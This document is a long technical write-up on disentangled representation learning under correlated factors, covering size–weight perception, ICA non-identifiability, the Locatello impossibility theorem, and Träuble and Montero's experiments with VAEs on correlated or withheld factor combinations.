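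The influence also seems to run mostly one way. Size strongly affects perceived weight, but Bays knows of only one study that looked for an effect of weight on perceived size, and it found none. That study had people lift glowing balls in the dark by pulling on a string, which may have weakened the effect, and vision is precise enough that any effect would probably be small. Still, if people had only a single merged feature, a change in either property should affect judgements of both.

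Smeets and Brenner (2023), in *The cost of aiming for the best answers*, give a more general reason to expect separate judgements. They argue that people judge each property of the world using whatever information is best for that judgement, and that the judgements need not agree. For example, after someone stares at a waterfall, a nearby rock seems to move upwards without seeming to get any higher. Motion is by definition a change of position, yet people can perceive one without the other. If people can perceive even features related by definition inconsistently, a correlation between two features is a weak reason to think that people merge them.

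People's beliefs about objects can also differ from their perceptions of them. In *Size Matters*, Buckingham and Goodale (2013) had 28 people lift large and small cubes that looked like either metal or polystyrene but all weighed 700 g. Before lifting them, the participants expected a larger weight difference between the two metal cubes than between the two polystyrene ones, but the size-weight illusion was about equally strong for both materials. Buckingham and Goodale infer that perceived heaviness depends on a single relationship between size and weight, even though people know that this relationship differs between materials.

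### Categories as bundles of features

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch made the best-known case for the importance of correlated features. In *Principles of Categorization* (1978), she wrote that the objects people perceive have "high correlational structure", meaning that some combinations of attributes are common, others are rare, and some never occur. Wings occur with feathers more often than with fur, and an object that looks like a chair is more likely to be suitable for sitting on than one that looks like a cat. On her account, natural categories such as birds follow clusters of attributes that tend to occur together.

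This partly supports the forum post, since people use such bundles all the time. But Rosch starts with someone who already perceives feathers, fur and wings as different attributes and can therefore notice which ones go together. English has words for the bundle, such as "bird", and for its parts, such as "wing". For size and weight, people use the separate words "big" and "heavy" far more often than words that roughly combine the two, such as "bulky" and "massive".

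### Which axes could people read in a model?

These experiments studied how people judge objects, and none asked anyone to read a model's code. The nervous system may use a code that people could not interpret if they saw it written down. The participants who couldn't answer the question about density are a small example of this.

Suppose a model encodes a metal cube whose log volume is one standard deviation below average and whose log mass is one standard deviation above. Separate latents would represent the cube as small and heavy. In principal components, it has average bigness and is 2.5 standard deviations heavier than average for its size. A large, light beach ball with the opposite values would also have average bigness. Few people would call either object average in size, so the composite axes seem likely to confuse readers when an object is small and heavy or large and light. For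 ordinary objects, however, readers could learn most of what they need to know about size and weight from the bigness score alone.

The code with a pure size axis and a correction for weight would describe the cube as small and 2.2 standard deviations heavier than expected for its volume. This is close to the forum post's phrase "small and dense", and it may be easier to read than either alternative. Testing this would require giving people the same objects in all three codes and comparing how accurately they can predict an object's properties or change a single property.

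## Why does dependence defeat methods that look for independent factors?

The codes in the previous section started from measured sizes and weights, but a disentanglement method usually receives only raw inputs, such as photographs, without those labels. Most methods therefore aim for latents that are statistically independent. This isn't enough even when the true factors are independent, because many different codes have independent latents and most of them mix the factors. If the true factors are dependent, the code with one latent for size and one for weight has dependent latents, so it doesn't meet the method's aim.

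### Independent components are not unique

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering hidden independent variables, called sources, from observed mixtures of them. For example, several microphones at a party each record a mixture of all the voices, and ICA is used to separate the voices. In symbols, x = f(s), where s is the sources, x is the observations and f is an unknown invertible mixing function. A solution counts as correct if each output depends on exactly one source, even if the order and units of the sources are not recovered.

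If the mixing is linear, there is usually only one solution. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Discrete-Time and Continuous-Time Signals* (2021) restates Comon's theorem: if the sources are independent and at most one is Gaussian (follows a bell curve), any linear unmixing that gives independent outputs recovers the sources, up to order and scale. This is because two linear mixtures of the same independent variables can be independent only if those variables are Gaussian. For example, if two independent variables are uniform between 0 and 1, their sum and difference are uncorrelated but detectably dependent, because when the sum is 2, both variables must be 1 and the difference must be 0.

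The sources ICA recovers need not be the features people name. Log weight is a linear mixture of log volume and log density. If these two were independent among fruit, and at most one of them were Gaussian, linear ICA applied to log volumes and log weights would return log volume and log density, but not log weight.

Gaussian sources are the exception to uniqueness. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes them as an old problem in factor analysis. A plot of two independent standard Gaussian variables is a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. The rotated coordinates are also independent and Gaussian, so the original axes cannot be recovered from the data.

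If the mixing can be any smooth invertible function, this trace disappears for every distribution. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain why with a construction that the statistician Darmois published in 1952. Take household objects again, and compute for each one the share of objects of the same volume that weigh no more than it does:

g(x₁, x₂) = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁)

Here x₁ is the object's volume and x₂ is its weight, so g is its weight percentile among objects of the same volume. These percentiles are uniformly distributed from 0 to 1 at every volume, so weight percentile is independent of volume. Together, the two still determine the weight.

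The same procedure works with other starting variables. One could start with weight and compute each object's size percentile among equally heavy objects, or start with volume multiplied by weight. Each choice gives a different pair of independent variables, and independence alone gives no reason to prefer one pair to another.

Hyvärinen and Pajunen (1999), in *Nonlinear independent component analysis*, proved that there are always infinitely many ways to transform the data into independent components if the mixing functions are unrestricted. *The Incomplete Rosetta Stone Problem* (2019) reviews their proof. Hyvärinen and Pajunen first replace each variable in turn with its percentile among cases that have the same values of all the earlier components. The resulting components are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. They then apply any one-to-one map that leaves this uniform distribution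 unchanged. With two components, for example, one can draw a circle inside the unit square and rotate each point within it about the centre by an angle that depends on its distance from the centre. This preserves areas, so the points still fill the square evenly and the two coordinates are still independent, but inside the circle each new coordinate depends on both of the old ones.

In *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?*, Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) point out that the percentile recipe produces independent components even when the sources are dependent. Finding independent latents therefore doesn't show that the true factors were independent, let alone that the latents match them.

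All of this assumes that the examples are separate draws from one distribution. Video frames and other ordered data contain extra information, which can make the sources recoverable.

### The impossibility theorem

Locatello and colleagues proved a version of this result for disentanglement. Their theorem starts with two or more independent factors z that have a probability density. It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the support of z onto itself with two properties:

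- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every component of f(z) changes with every factor. In symbols, ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, at almost every point u.

They prove it by building such a map in four steps:

1. Replace each factor by its percentile, which is uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each percentile into the corresponding value of a standard bell curve.
3. Rotate the resulting round cloud so that every new coordinate mixes all the old ones.
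4. Undo the second step and then the first.

The rotation doesn't change the cloud's distribution, and the other steps treat each coordinate separately. The final variables therefore have the same distribution as the original ones, even though different rotations give different maps.

Suppose two factors are each uniform between 0 and 1, and a map converts them to standard normal variables, rotates them by 45 degrees, and converts them back. The map sends (0.5, 0.5) to itself and (0.5, 0.9) to about (0.18, 0.82). Changing only the second factor therefore changes both output coordinates.

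Suppose a computer program draws images from the factors z. A second program could start from f(z), invert f to recover z, and draw the same images. Both programs produce every image with the same probability, so no method that uses only the images can determine which program made them, however many images it has. If the method's code has one latent for each factor of the first program, the code is entangled with respect to the second program's factors.

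The theorem covers only independent factors, but *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) predicts a similar result for dependent ones. Gresele and colleagues also note that when samples are drawn independently of one another, no fixed distribution over the latents is enough to identify them.

Unsupervised disentanglement may still work in practice despite the theorem. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) observes that the theorem doesn't account for any structure in how real data arise, and that a model may settle on the disentangled solution without supervision. But that success would come from a match between the data and the model's inductive biases, meaning its built-in tendencies toward certain solutions, because independence alone can't distinguish the right solution from the others.

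### What the training objectives reward

The main methods build independence into the objective of a variational autoencoder. They measure how far one distribution is from another with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(q ‖ p), which is the average of log(q/p) over values drawn from q. It is zero only if the distributions are identical.

For an input x, let q(z | x) be the encoder's cloud of plausible codes and p(z) the prior. An ordinary variational autoencoder maximises

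reconstruction accuracy − D(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

averaged over the dataset, where accuracy is the log-probability that the decoder gives to the original input. The β-VAE multiplies the penalty by a number β greater than 1.

To see what this penalty contains, let q(z) be the distribution of codes over the whole dataset. Locatello and colleagues split the average penalty into the mutual information I(x; z) between inputs and codes, and the divergence D(q(z) ‖ p(z)). If the prior is independent, the second part splits again, into the total correlation and a separate term for each latent. The total correlation is

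TC = D(q(z) ‖ q(z₁) × q(z₂) × … × q(z_d)),

the divergence between the actual joint distribution of the latents and the one they would have if they were independent. It is zero only if all the latents are independent of one another. For two latents it equals their mutual information. FactorVAE and β-TCVAE subtract an extra γ times the total correlation from the ordinary objective, which gives the following weights.

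| Part of the penalty | Effect of reducing it | VAE | β-VAE | FactorVAE and β-TCVAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I(x; z) | The code carries less information about the input | 1 | β | 1 |
| Total correlation | The latents become closer to independent | 1 | β | 1 + γ |
| Divergence of each latent from its own prior | Each latent becomes closer to a standard bell curve | 1 | β | 1 |

"Disentangling by Factorising", which introduced FactorVAE, argues that penalising I(x; z) is neither necessary nor desirable for disentanglement, so FactorVAE adds a penalty on the total correlation alone. The total correlation is hard to calculate exactly. FactorVAE estimates it by comparing real codes with artificial ones made by shuffling each latent separately across examples, while β-TCVAE uses a biased sampling estimate. DIP-VAE instead penalises the covariances between latents, so it targets only the linear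 part of the dependence.

Bays fitted a bivariate normal distribution with a correlation of 0.67 to the log volume and log mass of household objects. Two different codes could describe objects from this distribution completely. The first has a latent for size and a latent for weight. The second has a latent for size and a latent for weight percentile among objects of that size, converted to a normal distribution. Ignoring encoder noise, the total correlation is 0.298 nats (0.43 bits) for the first code and zero for the second. With γ = 10, the extra term in FactorVAE adds about 3 nats per object to the first code's loss and nothing to the second's.

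The β-VAE penalty alone does not distinguish these two codes. With an independent prior and independent noise on each latent, an object's penalty is a sum over latents, and each term depends only on that latent's centre and spread, so correlation across objects doesn't enter the sum. If both codes use the same noise, their average penalties are equal, because the code with correlated latents carries less information about the input, which exactly offsets its total correlation. Any disadvantage for separate size and weight latents must then come from how well the model fits the data.

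### A perfect fit requires entangled latents

In their Proposition 1, Träuble and colleagues show that such a disadvantage exists. They call a representation disentangled if each latent is a function of one factor and each factor affects one latent. The proposition makes three assumptions:

- The model has a fixed prior p(z) under which the latents are independent.
- The true factors c are dependent, so their distribution p*(c) is not the product of the separate distributions.
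- Some smooth one-to-one map f* with a smooth inverse turns p*(c) into p(z).

The conclusion is that the model can match the true distribution of the data if and only if its latents are entangled.

A disentangled model with an independent prior draws an object's size and weight separately. If half of all objects are big and half are heavy, a quarter of the objects it generates are big and light. Under the bell curve for real household objects, only about 13% are big and light. The model therefore generates too many big, light objects, such as beach balls, and too many small, heavy ones, such as lead fishing weights, so its output can't match the data.

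When the true factors are dependent, a disentangled model with independent latents can't fit the data perfectly. Each factor in such a model is a function of its own latent, so the factors are independent too, and the model's distribution over them, p_θ(c), is a product. The true distribution, p*(c), isn't a product, so the divergence D(p*(c) ‖ p_θ(c)) is greater than zero. Träuble and colleagues show that the divergence between the data distributions, p*(x) and p_θ(x), is the same. A model can fit perfectly if it uses f* to turn factors into latents, but by the argument above it must then be entangled.

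We can also calculate how much worse the best disentangled model is. For two factors and any product distribution q₁ × q₂,

D(p* ‖ q₁ × q₂) = I(c₁; c₂) + D(p*₁ ‖ q₁) + D(p*₂ ‖ q₂),

where p*₁ and p*₂ are the true distributions of the separate factors. The last two terms are zero if the model gets each factor's own distribution right, so the smallest possible shortfall is the mutual information between the factors. For size and weight, this is 0.298 nats per object. Over a sample the size of Bays's, with 223 objects, the expected difference in log-likelihood would be about 66 nats, which is strong evidence against the disentangled model. The advantage per object is small, however. The log-likelihood of an image is a sum over thousands of pixels, and a network that reconstructs images slightly better with a disentangled code could make up the difference.

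The impossibility theorem covers independent factors, for which a disentangled model can achieve the best possible fit, though infinitely many entangled models fit equally well. But when the factors are dependent and the prior is independent, the disentangled model fits strictly worse than the best entangled ones.

### How far the proposition reaches

The step from factors to data requires that each input determine its factors, a condition the proposition doesn't list. Without it, the shortfall in fit can be smaller than the mutual information, and sometimes zero. Suppose the inputs are photographs of sealed boxes that show size but give no clue to weight. A model that samples size and weight independently still produces exactly the right distribution of photographs, because its mistakes about weight don't show in them.

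The smooth map f* is a mild assumption for features such as log volume and log mass. If their joint density is smooth and positive everywhere, the percentile recipe gives a suitable map. But no smooth one-to-one map can turn yes-or-no features, such as "blond" and "male", into bell curves. The assumption also requires as many latents as factors, but Träuble and colleagues trained models with ten latents on every dataset.

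The penalty on the right code comes from the fixed prior. If the prior itself had a correlation of 0.67, a model with one latent for size and one for weight could fit perfectly, but the fit wouldn't identify that model because others would fit equally well. For example, let v be standardised log volume and m standardised log mass. The variable 1.34v − m has variance 1 and a correlation of 0.67 with v, so if v and m are jointly normal, the pair v and 1.34v − m has the same joint distribution as v and m. Replacing m with 1.34v − m amounts to recording every object that is heavier than expected for its size as lighter than expected by the same amount, and vice versa.

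The proposition describes the best possible fit, which real training rarely reaches. Variational autoencoders maximise a lower bound on the log-likelihood, and their networks learn some functions more easily than others. Träuble and colleagues therefore conclude only that these methods "might have a bias *against* disentanglement", and they trained thousands of models to find out how much any such bias matters.

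### Size and weight under a bell curve

The proposition guarantees that the best-fitting latents are entangled, but it doesn't say how. The bell curve for household objects gives a complete answer for linear codes. With r = 0.67, define

e = (m − rv) / √(1 − r²) = (m − 0.67v) / 0.742.

The covariance of v and m − rv is r − r = 0, and the variance of m − rv is 1 − r². So e has variance 1 and, under the bell curve, is independent of v. It is a rescaled version of the earlier feature that measures weight relative to size, and its percentile is the weight percentile from Darmois's construction.

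The pair v and e forms a round Gaussian cloud, so every rotation of it is also an independent pair:

z₁ = v cos θ + e sin θ

z₂ = e cos θ − v sin θ

The table gives four of these rotations, with the correlations of each latent with size and weight.

| Angle θ | First latent | With size, weight | Second latent | With size, weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | Size | 1.00, 0.67 | Weight relative to size | 0.00, 0.74 |
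| 24° | "Bigness" | 0.91, 0.91 | "Heavy for its size" | −0.41, 0.41 |
| 48° | Weight | 0.67, 1.00 | Smallness relative to weight | −0.74, 0.00 |
| −21° | Mostly size | 0.93, 0.36 | Mostly weight | 0.36, 0.93 |

At 24 degrees, the latents are the principal components from the previous section, rescaled to variance 1. The rotation by −21 degrees comes as close as an independent pair can to having one latent for size and one for weight, measured by the average correlation between each latent and its own feature. One rotation has a latent that matches size exactly, and another has a latent that matches weight exactly, but no rotation has both, because the two latents in every row are independent while v and m have a correlation of 0.67.

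All the rotations fit the data equally well and have a total correlation of zero, so neither the fit nor the independence of the latents can distinguish between them. Details of a method, such as the separate noise that a variational autoencoder adds to each latent, can still determine which rotation it learns, but that noise doesn't depend on which features people have names for.

Even in the rotation at 0 degrees, where the first latent is exactly size, changing that latent also changes weight. Raising it by one standard deviation while holding e fixed makes the object 0.67 standard deviations heavier. The earlier code that recorded "big" and "size and weight match" had the same problem.

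### A limit that remains with labels

Labelling the objects and training one latent to predict size and another to predict weight solves the problem of choosing among equally good codes. But it can't make the two latents independent, because of the following bound.

Suppose that latent z₁ determines size v and latent z₂ determines weight m, so that v = a(z₁) and m = b(z₂) for some functions a and b. Then

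I(z₁; z₂) ≥ I(v; m).

To prove the bound, we count the information that z₁ and v together contain about z₂ in two ways. Since z₁ determines v, adding v contributes nothing, so the total is I(z₁; z₂). If we instead count the information in v first and then whatever z₁ adds, the total is I(v; z₂) + I(z₁; z₂ | v). The second term can't be negative, so I(z₁; z₂) ≥ I(v; z₂). The same argument applied to z₂ and m gives I(v; z₂) ≥ I(v; m), and combining the two inequalities proves the bound.

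For the household objects, the two latents must therefore share at least 0.298 nats of mutual information. The bound holds for any network and any prior, whether z₁ and z₂ are single latents or groups, and it doesn't assume smooth maps or an optimal fit. Adding latents can't bring the total correlation of the code below this bound, because total correlation is at least as large as the mutual information between any two latents.

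If a penalty drives the mutual information between the two latents to zero, at least one of them must therefore stop determining its feature. The two latents together can still determine both features, as v and e do, but the second then responds to size as well as weight. Suppose the designer instead allows each latent to respond only to its own feature. Any size can occur with any weight under the bell curve, so the code can determine both features only if each latent determines its own. The bound makes that impossible for independent latents, so the penalty destroys information about the objects.

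The remaining codes can be strange. For example, one latent could record how far an object's size is from average but not whether it is big or small, and the other could record only whether its weight is above average. These latents are exactly independent under the bell curve because, at any distance from the average size, big and small objects are equally common, and big ones are heavy as often as small ones are light. Each latent responds to only one feature, but a tiny object and an equally unusual huge one get the same value on the size latent, so the only way to distinguish them is to guess from the weight latent.

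A weaker penalty leaves some dependence between the latents and loses some information about the features. Suppose each latent is its own feature plus independent Gaussian noise, rescaled to variance 1, and its correlation with that feature is ρ. The correlation between the two latents is then 0.67ρ². If ρ = 0.9, each latent still accounts for 81% of its feature's variance, and the mutual information between the latents falls from 0.298 to 0.174 nats. Reducing it to 0.057 nats requires ρ = 0.7, which leaves each latent accounting for only about half of its feature's variance.

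A designer who wants nearly independent latents has to give up much less when the dependence is weak. For example, the mutual information between blond hair and gender in the CelebA counts given earlier is only 0.08 bits.

A low penalty also doesn't prove that the latents people use are independent. FactorVAE and similar methods penalise dependence in the noisy codes that the encoder samples during training, but people usually use the mean of each code's distribution as the representation. Locatello and colleagues compared the sampled codes with the means on datasets with independent factors. As they strengthened the penalties, the total correlation of the sampled codes generally fell, while that of the means generally rose. The exception was the version of DIP-VAE that penalises the covariances of the means directly.

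## What happens when models are trained on correlated data?

A perfect fit to correlated data requires entangled latents. Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models in the first large-scale study of whether real training also produces them. They trained 2,880 without labels to see whether correlated factors end up in shared latents, and the other 1,380 to test a repair.

### How the study correlated the factors

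The study used three standard image datasets in which all factors vary independently. dSprites contains flat black-and-white pictures of a square, an ellipse or a heart. Shapes3D shows a coloured object in a coloured room, and MPI3D shows a robot arm holding an object.

Träuble and colleagues made five versions of these collections, each with one correlated pair of factors. Three versions use Shapes3D and correlate object size with azimuth (the angle from which the camera views the room), object colour with size, or object colour with azimuth. The dSprites version correlates a shape's orientation with its horizontal position, and the MPI3D version correlates the robot arm's two directions of movement.

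If both factors are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the probability of drawing an image with values c₁ and c₂ was proportional to

exp(−(c₁ − c₂)² / (2σ²)).

The probability of a combination is highest when the two values match and falls as the difference between them grows. It falls faster when σ is smaller, so a small σ confines the images to a narrow band around the line c₁ = c₂ and makes the correlation strong. If σ is infinite, all combinations are equally likely. The table shows what the formula implies for factors that vary continuously.

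| σ | Probability of opposite extremes, relative to matching values | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.000004 | 0.77 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 |

The correlation of 0.67 between log volume and log mass in household objects therefore lies between the study's two strongest settings.

For each dataset and each σ, the researchers trained 180 models, using six methods with six hyperparameter settings each and five random starts per setting. The methods were β-VAE, FactorVAE, β-TCVAE, two versions of DIP-VAE, and AnnealedVAE, a variant of β-VAE that gradually lets more information into the code.

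### Correlated factors end up in shared latents

To measure how much two factors share latents, Träuble and colleagues used a pairwise entanglement score, which they computed as follows:

1. Train decision trees on 10,000 examples to predict each factor from the latents.
2. Record how important each latent is for predicting each factor.
3. Link every latent to every factor, using these importances as the strengths of the links.
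4. Delete the links one by one, starting with the weakest. The score for two factors is the strength at which no chain of links connects them any more.

Suppose one latent has an importance of 0.5 for size and 0.4 for azimuth, and nothing else connects the two factors. The score is then 0.4, because removing the weaker connection is enough to separate them. If each factor had its own latent, the score would be close to zero.

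The table gives the average score for each correlated pair, with the median for the other pairs of factors in brackets.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | σ = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D, size and azimuth | 0.38 (0.09) | 0.26 (0.09) | 0.13 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.08) |
| Shapes3D, colour and size | 0.29 (0.07) | 0.28 (0.07) | – | – |
| Shapes3D, colour and azimuth | 0.25 (0.10) | 0.23 (0.09) | – | – |
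| dSprites, orientation and position | 0.17 (0.13) | 0.16 (0.13) | 0.14 (0.13) | 0.11 (0.13) |
| MPI3D, two arm movements | 0.20 (0.16) | 0.19 (0.16) | 0.17 (0.15) | 0.16 (0.15) |

In Shapes3D, the strongest correlation raises the score for size and azimuth almost fivefold, while the score for the other pairs hardly changes. At σ = 0.7 the effect is small, and Träuble and colleagues conclude that the models still disentangle weakly correlated factors.

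The effects on dSprites and MPI3D look much smaller, but for dSprites this depends on how one measures importance. Träuble and colleagues also computed the scores from the mutual information between latents and factors. By that measure, the score for the dSprites pair rises from 0.14 without correlation to 0.34 at σ = 0.2, a larger increase than for size and azimuth in Shapes3D (0.17 to 0.28). The score for the MPI3D pair still changes little, from 0.49 to 0.54, because it is high even when the two movements are independent. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Lost in Latent Space*, note that the arm's two axes affect the image in a complicated, non-linear way, which may be why models struggle to separate them even without correlation.

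All six methods had the problem. For size and azimuth at σ = 0.2, their average scores ranged from 0.28 for one version of DIP-VAE to 0.48 for FactorVAE, where lower is better. FactorVAE had the best score on the independent data, at 0.03. β-TCVAE, which also penalises total correlation, went from 0.05 on the independent data to 0.41, while AnnealedVAE went only from 0.11 to 0.32. These results would fit the idea that pushing harder for independent latents helps when the factors are independent and hurts when they are not. However, each average combines 30 models with different hyperparameters, so the ranking of the methods is only suggestive.

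### What the shared latents encode

Träuble and colleagues changed one latent at a time in individual models and decoded the results. In models trained on data with strongly correlated size and azimuth, two latents typically encoded both factors. Changing one latent increased size and azimuth together, along the correlation line, while changing the other moved across the line, increasing one factor and decreasing the other.

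These are the directions that principal component analysis would find, like "bigness" and "heavy for its size" for household objects. These models tended to learn this rotation, even though others would fit equally well. Träuble and colleagues mention a related theoretical result by Rolinek and colleagues, who showed in 2019 that variational autoencoders tend to learn directions like those of principal component analysis.

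Moving the second latent through its whole range often produced only images plausible under the training distribution. A model of household objects with the same problem would let a designer make an object somewhat heavy for its size, but might never produce anything as dense as a lead fishing weight.

Shared latents also make it harder to keep a protected attribute out of a decision. Träuble and colleagues treated one of two correlated factors as protected and predicted the other from the latent code. Unfairness rose with the strength of the correlation. They measured it with a score based on demographic parity, which requires predictions to have the same distribution for every value of the protected attribute. If two latents each encoded both height and sex, a bank couldn't remove sex by deleting one of them, and deleting both would also remove height.

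The usual overall disentanglement scores didn't reveal any of this. Träuble and colleagues calculated five of them and found no clear trend with correlation strength, whether they used correlated or independent test images. They partly blame averaging, because only one of the 15 pairs formed by Shapes3D's six factors was correlated. When they restricted the scores to the two correlated factors, only the DCI score, which is based on how exclusively each latent predicts one factor, clearly showed the entanglement.

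This casts doubt on some earlier, more favourable evidence. In 2018, Chen and colleagues correlated factors in a set of 3D faces and concluded that the β-TCVAE penalty could help separate them, but they relied on an overall score and did not study the structure of the latents in detail.

### Reconstructing combinations absent from training

The models handled unusual images better than one might expect given their entangled latents. Träuble and colleagues took the model with the best DCI score at σ = 0.2 and gave it images with combinations of size and azimuth that had practically zero probability in training, such as a large object at a small azimuth. The model reconstructed them correctly. When the researchers then varied the other factors, the images changed as expected.

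In a plot of the two shared latents, lines of equal size and lines of equal azimuth formed a slanted grid, and the codes of the new images extended this grid beyond the training data. Four other models, trained on the versions with correlated colour, showed similar patterns. Both factors could therefore be recovered from the shared latents, even for unusual combinations.

This part of the study is much less systematic than the pairwise scores. It relies on plots and reconstructions from a few models, and the main example is the best of 180.

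### Repairing the latents

If the two latents are a rotated version of size and azimuth, a little labelled data should be enough to rotate them back. Träuble and colleagues used the labels to find the two latents that best predicted the correlated factors. They then fitted a linear regression from these latents to the factors' true values and replaced the latents with the regression's predictions.

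| Labelled images | Score at σ = 0.2 | Score at σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

With 100 labels, the score for size and azimuth fell by more than half. More labels barely lowered it further, and at σ = 0.2 it stayed about twice as high as the score for the other pairs.

The linear repair fails if the two factors are spread over more than two latents, or if a factor such as colour has no natural order. For these cases, Träuble and colleagues trained a small neural network on 1,000 labelled images drawn from a distribution in which the factors were independent. The network reduced the score from 0.30 to 0.16 for colour and size, but only from 0.25 to 0.20 for colour and azimuth. Repairing a model of household objects in the same way would require finding enough large, light objects, such as beach balls, and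 small, heavy ones, such as fishing weights.

The other fix changes how the model is trained. Träuble and colleagues used Ada-GVAE, an existing method that learns from pairs of images differing in one factor, without being told which one. It compares the codes of the two images, estimates which latents are the same, and averages those across the pair. The remaining latent must then encode any difference between the images.

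This worked much better. Many of the 360 models trained this way got a perfect DCI score, even at σ = 0.2. Unfairness fell sharply, occasionally to zero.

The pairs helped even though they preserved the correlation. When the size changed, the experimenters drew the new size from those that were common at that azimuth, so the change was usually small, but nothing else changed with it. In a code with one latent along the correlation line and one across it, changing size alone would move both latents. A method that assumes only one latent changes should therefore favor separate latents for size and azimuth.

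Another 1,020 models were trained on pairs that an experimenter might produce by intervening. In the first set-up, a hidden common cause linked the two factors, so the experimenter could set either freely. In the second, one factor caused the other, and the experimenter could set only the cause freely. Both set-ups gave similarly good results, the second even at σ = 0.1.

Such pairs are easy to find for some features and impossible for others. A suitcase before and after packing differs in weight but not size. Neighbouring frames of a video may also differ in only a few factors. But, as Träuble and colleagues point out, nobody can change a person's race or sex to make a second photograph.

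Each dataset in the study had only one correlated pair of features, and the correlation was always linear with bell-shaped noise. Träuble and colleagues argue that this setup captures most of the relevant effects, but they don't extend their conclusions to strongly non-linear dependence. Real features would often violate both conditions, since feathers, wings and beaks all depend on one another. The images were also simple. dSprites and Shapes3D are computer-generated, and the MPI3D photographs show a single robot arm in a controlled setting. Träuble and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to high-resolution images.

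### Withholding combinations altogether

A more extreme way to make two factors dependent is to remove some of their combinations from the training data. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) did this with dSprites and Shapes3D to find out whether disentangled models could reconstruct the missing combinations. They used three levels of difficulty:

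- **One small gap.** They divided each of the five dSprites factors into three ranges and removed one of the 243 resulting combinations, which contained ellipses of a certain size and orientation in one corner.
- **A whole range.** They removed all squares from the right half of the image. The models still trained on squares on the left and on other shapes on the right.
- **Extrapolation.** They removed every shape from the right half, so the models had no examples of those positions.

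Removing squares from the right half creates surprisingly little dependence between shape and side. With three equally common shapes, the two share only 0.17 bits of mutual information, less than half the 0.43 bits shared by the volume and mass of household objects. However, the support no longer includes squares on the right.

Montero and colleagues trained ordinary variational autoencoders, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs with varying degrees of disentanglement. All of them could fill the small gap, but none could handle the whole range or extrapolate. More disentangled models did no better. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while disentangled ones drew a familiar shape there instead of the square. Even a decoder given the true factor values couldn't draw the missing combinations correctly.

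They also designed a harder task to encourage separate latents. The model received two images and an instruction naming one factor, and had to redraw the first image with that factor taken from the second. The table gives the model's disentanglement score (1 is perfect) and reconstruction loss (lower is better).

| Test on dSprites | Disentanglement | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
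| One small gap | 0.96 | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| A whole range | 0.71 | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 0.82 | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

In the 2022 experiments, Montero and colleagues tested whether the encoder or the decoder was responsible. They trained models on a version of the same task, often reaching disentanglement scores above 0.95, and then examined the codes for missing combinations. The encoders placed many of these close to codes for familiar combinations, so the error occurred before decoding. Encoders trained directly on the true factor values made similar errors.

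Montero and colleagues suspected that the outcome depends on whether the two factors affect the same part of the image. A model can learn floor colour and wall colour separately because they change different pixels, but shape and position jointly determine the same pixels, so the model also has to learn how they combine. The table shows results for a Wasserstein autoencoder, which requires the codes to match the prior only over the dataset as a whole.

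| Missing combinations | Same pixels? | Disentanglement | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: squares on the right | Yes | 0.98 | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| Shapes3D: pills in blue or purple | Yes | 0.97 | 7.5 | 224.2 |
| MPI3D: cylinders at one end of an arm movement | Yes | 0.98 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Shapes3D: warm floors with cold walls | No | 0.95 | 5.9 | 32.9 |
| MPI3D: cylinders or spheres with a salmon background | No | 0.97 | 1.7 | 2.5 |

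Within each dataset, the loss rises much less when the factors affect different pixels. A second version of the model did better on floors and walls, with a loss of 5.1 in training and 6.4 in the test. The five tests withheld different amounts of data, but this doesn't seem to explain the pattern. The floor-and-wall test removed fewer combinations than the pill test, but the salmon-background test removed more than the other MPI3D test.

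The effect of a gap in the training data also depends on where the gap is. Montero and colleagues used images of a single circle that varied only in position, and excluded from training those with the circle either in the middle or in one corner. The loss rose from 116 to 158 for the middle and from 114 to 4,313 for the corner. A model can interpolate across a gap in the middle because training examples surround it.

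These failures are hard to reconcile with the successful reconstructions that Träuble and colleagues reported. One likely reason for the difference is that none of the feature pairs they correlated included shape. Montero and colleagues found that their models usually got position or colour right in the missing combinations but got the shape wrong. *Right for the Right Latent Factors* (2022) reports the same error in Shapes3D. Given an unfamiliar combination of colour and shape, baseline models usually reproduced the colour but often drew the shape that had appeared with that colour in training. But shape can't be the whole explanation, because the missing corner involved only position. The two groups also judged success differently. Träuble and colleagues relied mainly on examples and plots for a few models, while Montero and colleagues also used average losses.

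Recognising missing combinations from the code is also difficult. *Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) trained classifiers to identify the shape and size of objects from the codes of disentanglement models. For β-VAE, accuracy on both features together fell from 89% on ordinary test images to 0% on missing combinations in dSprites, from nearly 100% to 15% in Shapes3D, and from 91% to 2% in MPI3D. These figures are adjusted so that guessing scores 0%.

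### Newer kinds of model

Few studies seem to have repeated these correlation experiments directly on newer models. The closest is *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias* (2025), which tests a method that does not penalise dependence between latents. The method was trained on versions of Shapes3D with one, two or three correlated pairs at σ = 0.1, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.94 if σ has the same meaning as in the earlier study.

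| Correlated pairs | FactorVAE score | DCI score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.975 | 0.837 |
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.798 |
| 2 | 0.997 | 0.806 |
| 3 | 0.965 | 0.801 |

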